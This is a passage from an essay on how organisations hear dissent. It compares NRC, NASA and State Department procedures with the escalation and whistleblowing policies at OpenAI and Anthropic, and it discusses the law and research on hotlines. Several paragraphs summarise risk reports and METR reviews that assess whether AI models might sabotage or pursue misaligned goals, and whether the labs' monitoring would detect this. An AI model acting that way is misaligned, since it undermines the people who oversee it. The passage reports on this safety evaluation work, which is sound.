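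A filer who wants to stay unknown can have a manager submit the objection, but fully anonymous filings go through a different channel. While the case is open, the filer can, after coordinating with management, discuss it with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, even in a public meeting. The filer can also ask the agency to consider publishing the file when the case closes.

The process differs from raising the issue with the same boss again because the panel examines whether the filer is right, and a manager who rejects the panel's advice has to do so on the record.

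### Few filings and limited trust

According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff use the two procedures about ten times or fewer. This could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file.

There is evidence that staff fear dissenting. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a survey of people who had refused to concur. Of those who answered, 75% said they received poor performance reviews afterward, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. An NRC spokesman pointed out that the head of the risk analysis division had filed an objection and kept his job, but a senior manager's experience may not reassure a junior engineer.

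People who filed Differing Professional Opinions gave a more favorable account that year. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, which left out anyone who had quit in frustration. Nine of the 12 replied, and all nine said management had heard their views.

The NRC's inspector general confirmed that several people received lower ratings soon after refusing to concur, but could not show that their filings were the cause, according to a study of reprisals released with the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study also collected surveys of the whole staff.

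| Share of NRC staff who agreed | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

In 2015 about 62% of staff said they would use the procedures and about 15% said they would not. Of those who would not, 82% feared negative consequences, so fear was keeping roughly one employee in eight from using the procedures. About a third of all staff thought that filing hurt a person's career, and about half didn't know whether it did.

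The NRC blacked out the filers' own answers before releasing the study, because so few people had filed that the percentages might identify them. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, obtained an uncensored page. He reported in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that 100% of those who answered the 2016 survey about Differing Professional Opinions had experienced negative consequences, but acknowledged that this could be a single person. An AI lab with two or three formal dissents a year would have the same difficulty showing that dissenters come to no harm.

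### Whether filing changes decisions

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the NRC, points out that an objection can improve a decision only if someone files it and the reviewers recognize that it is right. If 60% of people with a sound objection file it and reviewers accept half of those, then 30% of sound objections succeed. Rejections can also reduce filing, because colleagues who watch a sound objection fail are less likely to file their own.

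Harrison did not report how often filings had changed a decision. The review gathered more than 400 complaints and suggestions for fixing them, but the NRC's tracking data were enough to confirm only the complaint that cases took too long. People interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if no filing ever changed anything, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That treats staff decently, but a lab that wants to prevent bad releases also needs to know whether the hearings help prevent them. A year after each dissent, it could ask outside experts which side had the better argument, without telling them which side won.

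Filers mostly complained to Harrison's project that the procedures were ineffective, while the managers who ruled on cases mostly complained that the procedures took too much effort. The changes that the NRC announced in March 2026, under pressure from Congress and the White House to work faster, mainly address the managers' complaint. Nuclear News reported that objections to drafts had historically taken 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for Differing Professional Opinions fell from 135 business days to 11 to 21.

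Some of the time was probably saved without making reviews less thorough, since reviewers now work on a case full-time instead of fitting it around their other duties. Staff also rank each objection by its safety significance and give the less significant ones fewer resources. This makes sense unless the ranking depends on the assumption in dispute. Someone who believes the 20% score would rank the researcher's objection as minor, though it would be major if she is right. The NRC's head of operations said reviews would remain as thorough, but the two trial runs he cited, which averaged 7.5 days, showed only that reviews were faster.

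AI labs need an even faster procedure when a release is days away. The NRC lets managers with a compelling reason sign a document before the review of an objection is complete. That is tolerable when the agency can amend the document later, but much less so when a lab can't undo a release.

### NASA's "no-go" signatures

NASA's dissent procedure, created after the loss of *Columbia*, distinguishes people who disagree but are willing to support a decision from people who think the matter is important enough for higher management to review. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write a document setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons, and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can keep appealing as far as NASA's administrator.

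The joint document is worth copying at AI labs. The researcher and her team lead would have to agree on a sentence such as "The model scored 20% with one attempt and 45% with ten." An executive could then see that they disagree about how many attempts a real user would make, not about the test results. Writing the document together would also force the team lead to find out why the researcher objects.

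NASA also separated technical authority from the authority to run a project, so that engineers and safety officials can object through a chain of command that doesn't answer to the project manager. This makes it less likely that the person who causes a problem can also block warnings about it. When the NRC compared NASA's system with its own, Harrison noted that NASA also accepted anonymous dissents and had an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps settle disputes. But NASA measured how well its system worked only through staff survey questions.

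In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after *Columbia*, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both formally recorded that the shuttle was "no-go" because they worried that foam could again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They didn't press the matter, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

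The safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since a flight with a one-in-50 chance of disaster ends safely 98% of the time. But Griffin made the decision knowing that his two most senior technical officials disagreed and why they did. Both were powerful enough to say no in front of everyone, so the case is weaker evidence about whether the system works for an engineer several levels down.

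### The Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with foreign policy. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that works directly for the secretary of state, so a diplomat in an embassy can raise a disagreement without going through the ambassador. The channel's rules call for an acknowledgment within two working days and normally a substantive reply within 30 to 60.

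In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, later said he had read the message, replied and taken it into account. The warning reached him quickly, but Kabul fell about a month after they sent it, which left little time to act.

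Leaders can also undermine such a channel with a few words. When about 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary said they should get with the program or leave. The department's rules against retaliation still applied, but a junior diplomat might reasonably have given more weight to the press secretary's remark.

### Assigned dissent and imagined failure

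These procedures depend on someone who disagrees and is willing to say so. A lab can't count on having such a person in every release meeting, so it may be tempted to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the release.

In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who actually hold the minority view. Small groups heard either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with an authentic dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. In a related study that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to prompt people to think of more support for the view they already held.

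An appointed critic can be easy to dismiss because everyone knows the critic is playing a role. The critic may also stop once the objections become awkward. And a group that has politely listened to a devil's advocate may become overconfident because it feels it has considered the other side.

But authentic dissent is a high standard to compare devil's advocacy against. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than following an expert's recommendation alone. Appointing a critic is therefore probably better than having none, but worse than finding someone who already has doubts. To find that person, a chair can ask everyone to write down privately how likely they think the release is to go badly. If one tester writes 30% and everyone else writes 2%, the tester should speak first.

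In a premortem, everyone criticizes a plan, including those who support it. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007. Before a release, the leader tells the team to imagine that it is six months later and the release has been a disaster. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading one aloud until every reason has been listed. People who would hesitate to call the plan unsafe may find it easier to raise concerns this way, because the leader has told them to assume it failed.

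A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, whether they placed it in the past or the future. Klein cited the study for his claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%, but the researchers didn't test whether the reasons were correct. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That helps if a team is overconfident, as project teams often are, but it would also lower confidence in a good plan.

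Neither experiment measured whether people revealed a doubt they had been hiding. A premortem takes perhaps an hour, so a lab loses little by trying one. The lab could then count the serious problems listed in the premortem but missing from the draft risk assessment.

### Who hears an objection at OpenAI

Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

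Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, the compliance team handles concerns from staff who think a lawful release is a mistake, though OpenAI's announcement of the policy named no department for this. Staff should normally raise such concerns in ordinary discussions first. If they escalate one, the compliance team consults experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it.

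OpenAI's compliance process checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and an NRC panel also checks whether the decision is correct. If executives saw only the 20% score, either process should bring the 45% score to their attention, so the difference matters little to the researcher. If they saw both scores and chose to release anyway, OpenAI's process could end there, but an NRC panel would still examine whether ten attempts was a realistic test.

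OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review is over, but it doesn't promise written reasons. The policy also doesn't require the Safety Advisory Group to record its members' dissents or show them to the board, so the board committee could receive the same recommendation after a five-to-four split as after a unanimous vote.

### Who hears an objection at Anthropic

Anthropic gives internal criticism a more definite route to the board, at least for its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, in-house experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and their feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go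 ahead with the company's plans.

They must then send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. So if the researcher criticizes a test in her feedback, her criticism should reach people above the chief executive. At least 200 employees also receive the full report and can object if it leaves something out. That is about 4% of a staff of 5,300, but far more people than sit on a release panel.

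The board normally sees the criticism only after executives have approved the report. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The policy also doesn't require anyone to answer the feedback, so an executive could approve a report with six serious criticisms attached and leave the directors to work out which ones matter. Adding the equivalent of the NRC's Section C, with a short reply to each serious criticism, would fix this with little extra work.

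Another gap is that Anthropic can release several models between Risk Reports, but the rule about sending internal feedback to the board covers only those reports. The policy does require a separate risk analysis for a significantly more capable model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant releases. Still, someone who objects to a particular release may have to rely on her managers to pass the objection on.

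Anthropic has tried publishing internal criticism. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act on their own against human interests. Anthropic released the report with a review signed by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and another by METR. Named reviewers have a reason to be careful because their own reputations are at stake, but they also know that their employer will read what they write.

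### METR as an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer can tell the board and the public something that employees are afraid to say or that managers have filtered out. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. The company also seeks reviewers whose income doesn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

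Anthropic must arrange such a review only if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, and the reviewer needs the Trust's approval.

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 after reading an unredacted version, and later reviewed Anthropic's revised report. METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research.

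On October 20, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

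A simple vote on whether the risk was low would have hidden this disagreement, the most useful part of the review, from a board, because Anthropic and METR would both have voted yes. The disagreement matters because if the models are safe mainly due to what they can't do, each improvement in their abilities makes them less safe, and the company needs better safeguards before the next one.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without that access, METR would probably have been too reassuring. Anthropic deserves credit for showing damaging material to a reviewer who was free to publish an unfavorable opinion.

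METR is still not a fully independent channel for bad news, because it starts from a report that Anthropic's staff wrote. It can miss a doubt that a tester never wrote down as easily as the chief executive can. METR could reduce this problem by interviewing a random sample of testers without their managers present and asking what they would have added to the report.

Outside reviews can also come too late. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive has already approved a Risk Report by the time reviewers comment on it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may later require this. Finishing them before the chief executive decides would help more, because a bad review could then still delay a release.

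## How the reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI work, and whether hotlines help

Reporting channels are mainly for employees who think a lab has broken its own rules, while dissent procedures and outside reviews are used to examine whether it is making a good decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their policies for such reports, so outsiders can see how each company says it handles them.

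Suppose the researcher tells her team lead that the model scored 45% with ten attempts, but he sends the executives a report with only the 20% score. She asks him to correct it and he doesn't. She now suspects the company is breaking its safety framework.

### A report at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy on reporting violations of the RSP. It released an expanded version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24. The new version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation.

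The researcher could start by asking whether leaving out a test result breaks the RSP. The question is reasonable because version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to document the tests of each model it covers and their results. An informal question doesn't count as a report, so she can ask without accusing anybody. This should help newcomers, who often can't tell what is normal, and people who think they need solid data before they speak. But Anthropic's promise in the RSP to investigate and document reports doesn't cover questions. If a colleague reassures her and she drops the matter, the board may never hear of it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by counting informal questions by topic, since four people asking about the same missing result would probably justify an investigation.

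A researcher at Anthropic who decides to report a concern can send an email or use an anonymous hotline. The hotline runs on software from the compliance company NAVEX, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns. The researcher can open the reporting site from her own computer, and she gets a password so she can return to answer questions. As AIWI reads the policy, staff at outside research and testing organizations can apparently use the channel too.

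By default, a report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when Anthropic published the policy. Staff must also be able to choose another recipient, including at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Whoever receives the report must decide whether it describes a possible violation and who should look into it.

The researcher may want that choice because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant releases and decides how to interpret the RSP, and could end up judging a complaint about a release they approved. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. That rule clearly covers an accusation that the officer hid the 45% score, but it's less clear whether it covers a complaint that the officer read the policy too generously. Replacing the autonomy tasks in the RSP's first year raised a question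 of that kind.

Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms, and keep a record. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, so an executive who dismisses a report can't hide its existence from the directors. But the RSP doesn't specify how much detail the updates must include, and "one report, not substantiated" might be enough to comply. The board hears promptly only about confirmed violations that involve a material safety risk. The RSP also sets no deadline for the investigation and doesn't require progress updates for the reporter.

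### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI has separate reporting paths for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Staff can report misconduct to their manager, compliance, HR, legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports in writing or by voice. They can raise safety concerns with compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

The researcher would have trouble predicting her report's path. OpenAI treats a violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if it was intentional, and it lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of an AI safety concern. Her report is therefore about misconduct if the team lead left out the 45% to get the release approved, but about a safety concern if he didn't realize the framework required the figure. She can't know which until somebody asks him, and only the misconduct path has an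 investigator whose job is to ask. The compliance team could move a case that started on the wrong path, since it manages the Integrity Line and oversees the review of reports.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator determines whether anyone violated a law or policy, then shares the findings with the appropriate manager to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days.

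OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing some complaints, including those about retaliation. This is a good idea, but it would miss a poor performance review five months later. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion makes sense, because a manager has to be able to criticize someone who once filed a report. But poor reviews were the most common complaint among the NRC staff who had refused to concur, and an investigator would have to work out whether such a review was honest.

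OpenAI's path for AI safety concerns is looser. The company states that it is "not considered a formal investigation". The policy gives no deadlines for this path, whereas an employee who reports padded expenses can expect an answer within two business days.

Keeping this path informal can be justified, because many safety concerns are disagreements, and people explain their reasoning more freely when nobody is looking for a culprit. The lack of deadlines is harder to defend. But if the researcher reported on Wednesday and the release was on Friday, even the misconduct path would be too slow, because OpenAI might only have acknowledged her report by then. Neither company's policy promises to delay a release while it investigates a report, so she would also need to tell whoever can postpone the release.

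| | Anthropic: RSP violations | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Possible violations of the RSP | Violations of law or company policy, including intentional violations of AI safety policies | Possible harm from OpenAI's technology, including noncompliance with its safety framework |
| Recipient | Responsible Scaling Officer or another leader; a board member if the report concerns the officer | Manager, compliance, HR, legal, security or Integrity Line | Compliance or Integrity Line, if ordinary discussion fails |
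| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlines | "Promptly" | Acknowledgment in 2 business days, update in 30 days | None |
| Board notice | Quarterly for all reports; promptly if confirmed and a material safety risk | Audit Committee, depending on seriousness | Safety and Security Committee, if compliance escalates |
| Appeal | None in the RSP | None | None |

Anonymity may protect the researcher less than either company intends. OpenAI says it can't access metadata that would identify people who report anonymously through the Integrity Line. But if she is the only one of six team members who tried ten attempts, her team lead will know at once who reported him. Anonymous channels work better the more people have noticed a problem. An investigator could give her some cover by requesting test logs from several teams at once.

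### When the rule itself is too weak

Now suppose the executives saw both scores and everyone followed the RSP. The researcher complains that the RSP doesn't require testers to allow ten attempts. The main gap in Anthropic's reporting system is that its noncompliance channel doesn't cover a complaint like hers, because she isn't claiming that anyone broke the policy.

The gap widens whenever a company loosens its policy. When Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six in October 2024, a four-month interval was no longer a reportable violation, even if a tester thought it was as dangerous as before.

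Vague commitments cause a similar problem. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report in the last six months. But in the RSP, Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. An employee who thinks the company has done so would have to show why it changed the goal. The RSP also calls for an outside review roughly once a year, but that review covers whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, not whether the results were good.

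Staff can also take such a complaint elsewhere. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a general forum where employees can suggest safety improvements, separate from the anonymous channel for violations. Staff can also criticize a draft Risk Report or argue with the chief executive on Slack. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A proposal to tighten the policy therefore needs the support of the two executives whose decisions it would restrict.

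OpenAI's policy is better in this respect. Its examples of safety concerns include gaps in launch processes and insufficient protection against known risks, so the researcher could report that the framework is too weak. Under the 2024 version, OpenAI referred concerns about business and policy decisions back to the teams responsible for those decisions. Compliance can now escalate a safety concern, but if it closes the case because the right people made the decision, nobody has to judge whether the framework is strong enough.

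Anthropic could close most of the gap by accepting reports that the RSP is inadequate and adding them to the quarterly board update, each with a short reply from the Responsible Scaling Officer. To save the directors' time, it could combine reports that make the same point, so that ten requests for the same stricter test become one paragraph noting that ten employees asked for it.

### What the law requires

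California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic risk or violations of the act. According to the text published by FindLaw, the company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer or director accused in a report is excluded from that sharing, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Companies must also post notices, inform new hires, and give staff a yearly written notice that staff must acknowledge, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

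The channel is for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the danger must also meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

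Employees who report a violation of law have wider protection. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish under it, and any employee who reports that a company has broken the act is protected, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Not every violation of the RSP is illegal, because Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the California law. A company that follows a weak framework isn't violating it, so the law partly shares the gap in Anthropic's channel. A covered employee who thinks the framework is too weak is protected only if she reasonably believes the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

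The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, these include former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People who go public are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when they have already reported the problem and no timely action followed, or when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

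Since August 2, 2026, the directive has also covered reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. European officials launched a secure tool for such reports in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher in Dublin who thinks her company's framework is too weak could therefore argue that it violates the act, though regulators might disagree. Her colleague in San Francisco can't easily make the same argument under SB 53.

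As of August 2026, the United States still had no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and it went to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

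The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. This would help someone whose complaint is that the rules are too weak. But the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) found that the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The defense amendment does cover contractors.

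Congress could also weaken the existing protection. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lab employees in California could lose SB 53's protections if Congress passed such a law without exempting or replacing them.

### AIWI's assessment and the labs that publish nothing

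AIWI reviewed OpenAI's original three-page policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new 13-page version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI welcomed the larger role for compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the deadlines. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so the recommendations may not have caused these changes. The count is also generous because it treats partly and fully met recommendations alike.

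AIWI found no way for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or go directly to the board's safety committee. It also couldn't tell how independent the compliance team was from the legal department and executives, or whether staff could enforce the promise of protection in court. Before 2026, reports went largely through the legal department, whose job is to protect the company. A compliance team that answers to the same executives might not be much more independent.

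OpenAI's policy also lacked several of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, the annual notice and a separate process for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to accuse a vice president can rely only on what the policy says.

Anthropic's policy is narrower. AIWI called it partial because it covers only the RSP, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. But AIWI credited Anthropic as the first lab to publish its policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. OpenAI had published its policy in 2024 after a controversy over its exit agreements. Anthropic was also the first to commit publicly to monitoring how its reporting system works.

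As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies, according to AIWI. A month earlier, it had listed the French company Mistral among the labs that had published nothing or only fragments. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would be willing to publish theirs. AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication from an AI company it declined to name.

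It's hard to see what a lab would lose by publishing statistics on the cases its reporting channel handles. Companies in other industries routinely do so, including the chip equipment maker ASML. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published such statistics. None of the major AI companies regularly does, though Anthropic once gave METR some information about its channel's use.

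### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would be useless, or even a trap. At least one former insider said managers automatically found out when somebody took training on how to report.

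One person who answered its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Milliken and colleagues found a similar fear in other industries, where employees worried about being labeled troublemakers.

AIWI didn't report how many people it asked or what percentage gave each answer. It campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, so people with a bad experience may have been more willing to talk to it. The findings are a reason for a lab to survey its own staff, but they can't show whether one lab is more trusted than another.

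Events outside the channel can also affect trust in it. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, colleagues will probably think about the dismissals before deciding whether to report anything.

Trust matters because a channel helps only if people use it. In the earlier example, a warning that had to pass through five fairly reliable managers reached the chief executive 33% of the time. If the company adds a hotline that delivers 80% of the warnings it receives, and one in five employees whose warnings got lost would use it, the chance of delivery rises to 44%. If three in five would use it, the chance rises to 65%. If the hotline delivered every warning it received but still only one in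 five would use it, the chance would be 46%.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal reporting channels, especially if the legal department handles reports. It bases this advice partly on *Digital Realty*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law for reporting securities fraud, don't cover people who report only internally.

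The statistics behind this advice are less persuasive. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. But most people report internally first, including 75% of those whose reports succeeded at the commission in 2021. A company also can't retaliate for an outside report it doesn't know about. Measuring the risk of internal reporting would require knowing how many people reported internally and suffered no harm, and they rarely appear in legal records.

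### What research on hotlines has found

In 2020 the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 public American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over three years.

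Reports may let managers fix a problem before anyone sues. Or well-run companies may both encourage reports and commit fewer offenses, in which case good management would explain the result. Either way, the study is decent evidence that executives shouldn't treat a rising number of reports as bad news. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because a flawed test of a model may never lead to a lawsuit, or may lead to one only after a disaster.

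AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software. Of the companies that had lost money to misconduct, a third said reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the loss. EQS benefits from this result, and companies could count only the losses they had found.

For a study published in 2020, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted nearly 250 companies through their hotlines with questions about possible misconduct. At about one in five, he ran into obstacles such as disconnected phone numbers or web addresses that didn't work. Executives at these companies could easily have mistaken the resulting lack of reports for good behavior.

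A lab can copy this test cheaply. Its board could hire an outside firm to send questions through the email address and the anonymous site without warning the people who answer them. The firm would record how long each reply took, whether the question reached the right person, and whether anyone tried to identify the sender. The firm should ask about invented situations and not accuse real employees.

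The firm would need to send more than a handful of test messages. If it sends ten and all get through, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 30 successes, the limit falls to about 10%.

### Why zero reports would be a bad sign

NAVEX publishes an annual benchmark based on the reports its customers receive. In 2024 the median organization received 1.57 reports for every 100 employees. At that rate, a company with 5,300 employees, as Anthropic had in September 2026, would receive about 83 reports a year.

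Most of those would concern ordinary workplace matters, such as harassment or a manager's conduct. Nobody has published what share would concern AI safety, so the 2% in the table is an assumption. The table is also based on the assumption that reports arrive independently, so the chance of receiving none is *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number.

| Staff | Expected reports a year | Chance of none | Expected safety reports | Chance of none |
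|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 46% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 150 | 2.4 | 9% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 4,500 (OpenAI) | 71 | almost zero | 1.4 | 24% |
| 5,300 (Anthropic) | 83 | almost zero | 1.7 | 19% |

If a lab of several thousand people received no reports on any subject for a year, its staff almost certainly didn't know about the channel, didn't trust it or couldn't get it to work. As with the hospital drug errors, a low count can result from less reporting or from fewer problems. The median is a rough guide, since half of organizations receive fewer reports and AI researchers may differ from other employees. But even at a fifth of the median rate, Anthropic would receive about 17 reports.

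A single year without safety reports means much less. At the assumed 2%, it would happen at Anthropic about one year in five. The chance of three such years in a row would be less than 1% if the company stayed the same size. A board that receives quarterly updates should therefore look at several years of safety reports together. It should also ask for the number of reports on all subjects, because dozens of complaints about managers would show that the channel works even if there were none about models.

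The number of reports is nearly useless for a group the size of METR or Apollo Research, because an organization of 50 people would often go a year without one even if everyone trusted the channel completely. Its director would learn more by having an outsider privately ask each person whether they had seen anything that year they would have been afraid to report.

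## Contracts, secrecy and dismissal as costs of speaking

Employees may not use even a well-run reporting channel if the consequences of speaking are too severe. A lab can make a departing employee promise not to criticize it, or dismiss someone over how they handled information. Most of these deterrents get stronger as a lab grows, even if its leaders don't want to silence anyone.

### Equity and the price of an objection

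AI labs pay their staff partly in equity, which typically vests over about four years. An employee who leaves normally keeps the equity that has vested, but she loses the rest.

Suppose a lab grants a researcher $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and the shares rise fivefold in value in the first two. Losing her job at that point would also cost her $5 million in unvested shares. If she thinks contradicting an executive raises her risk of dismissal by one percentage point, the objection has an expected cost of $50,000, even if her manager has never threatened anybody.

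Growth can also make staff more independent. The same researcher has vested shares worth another $5 million, and may decide she can afford to lose her job. But the shares help her only if she can sell them. Employees of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges a sale, so they still depend on its goodwill after they leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which most people would consider pay they had already earned.

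Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

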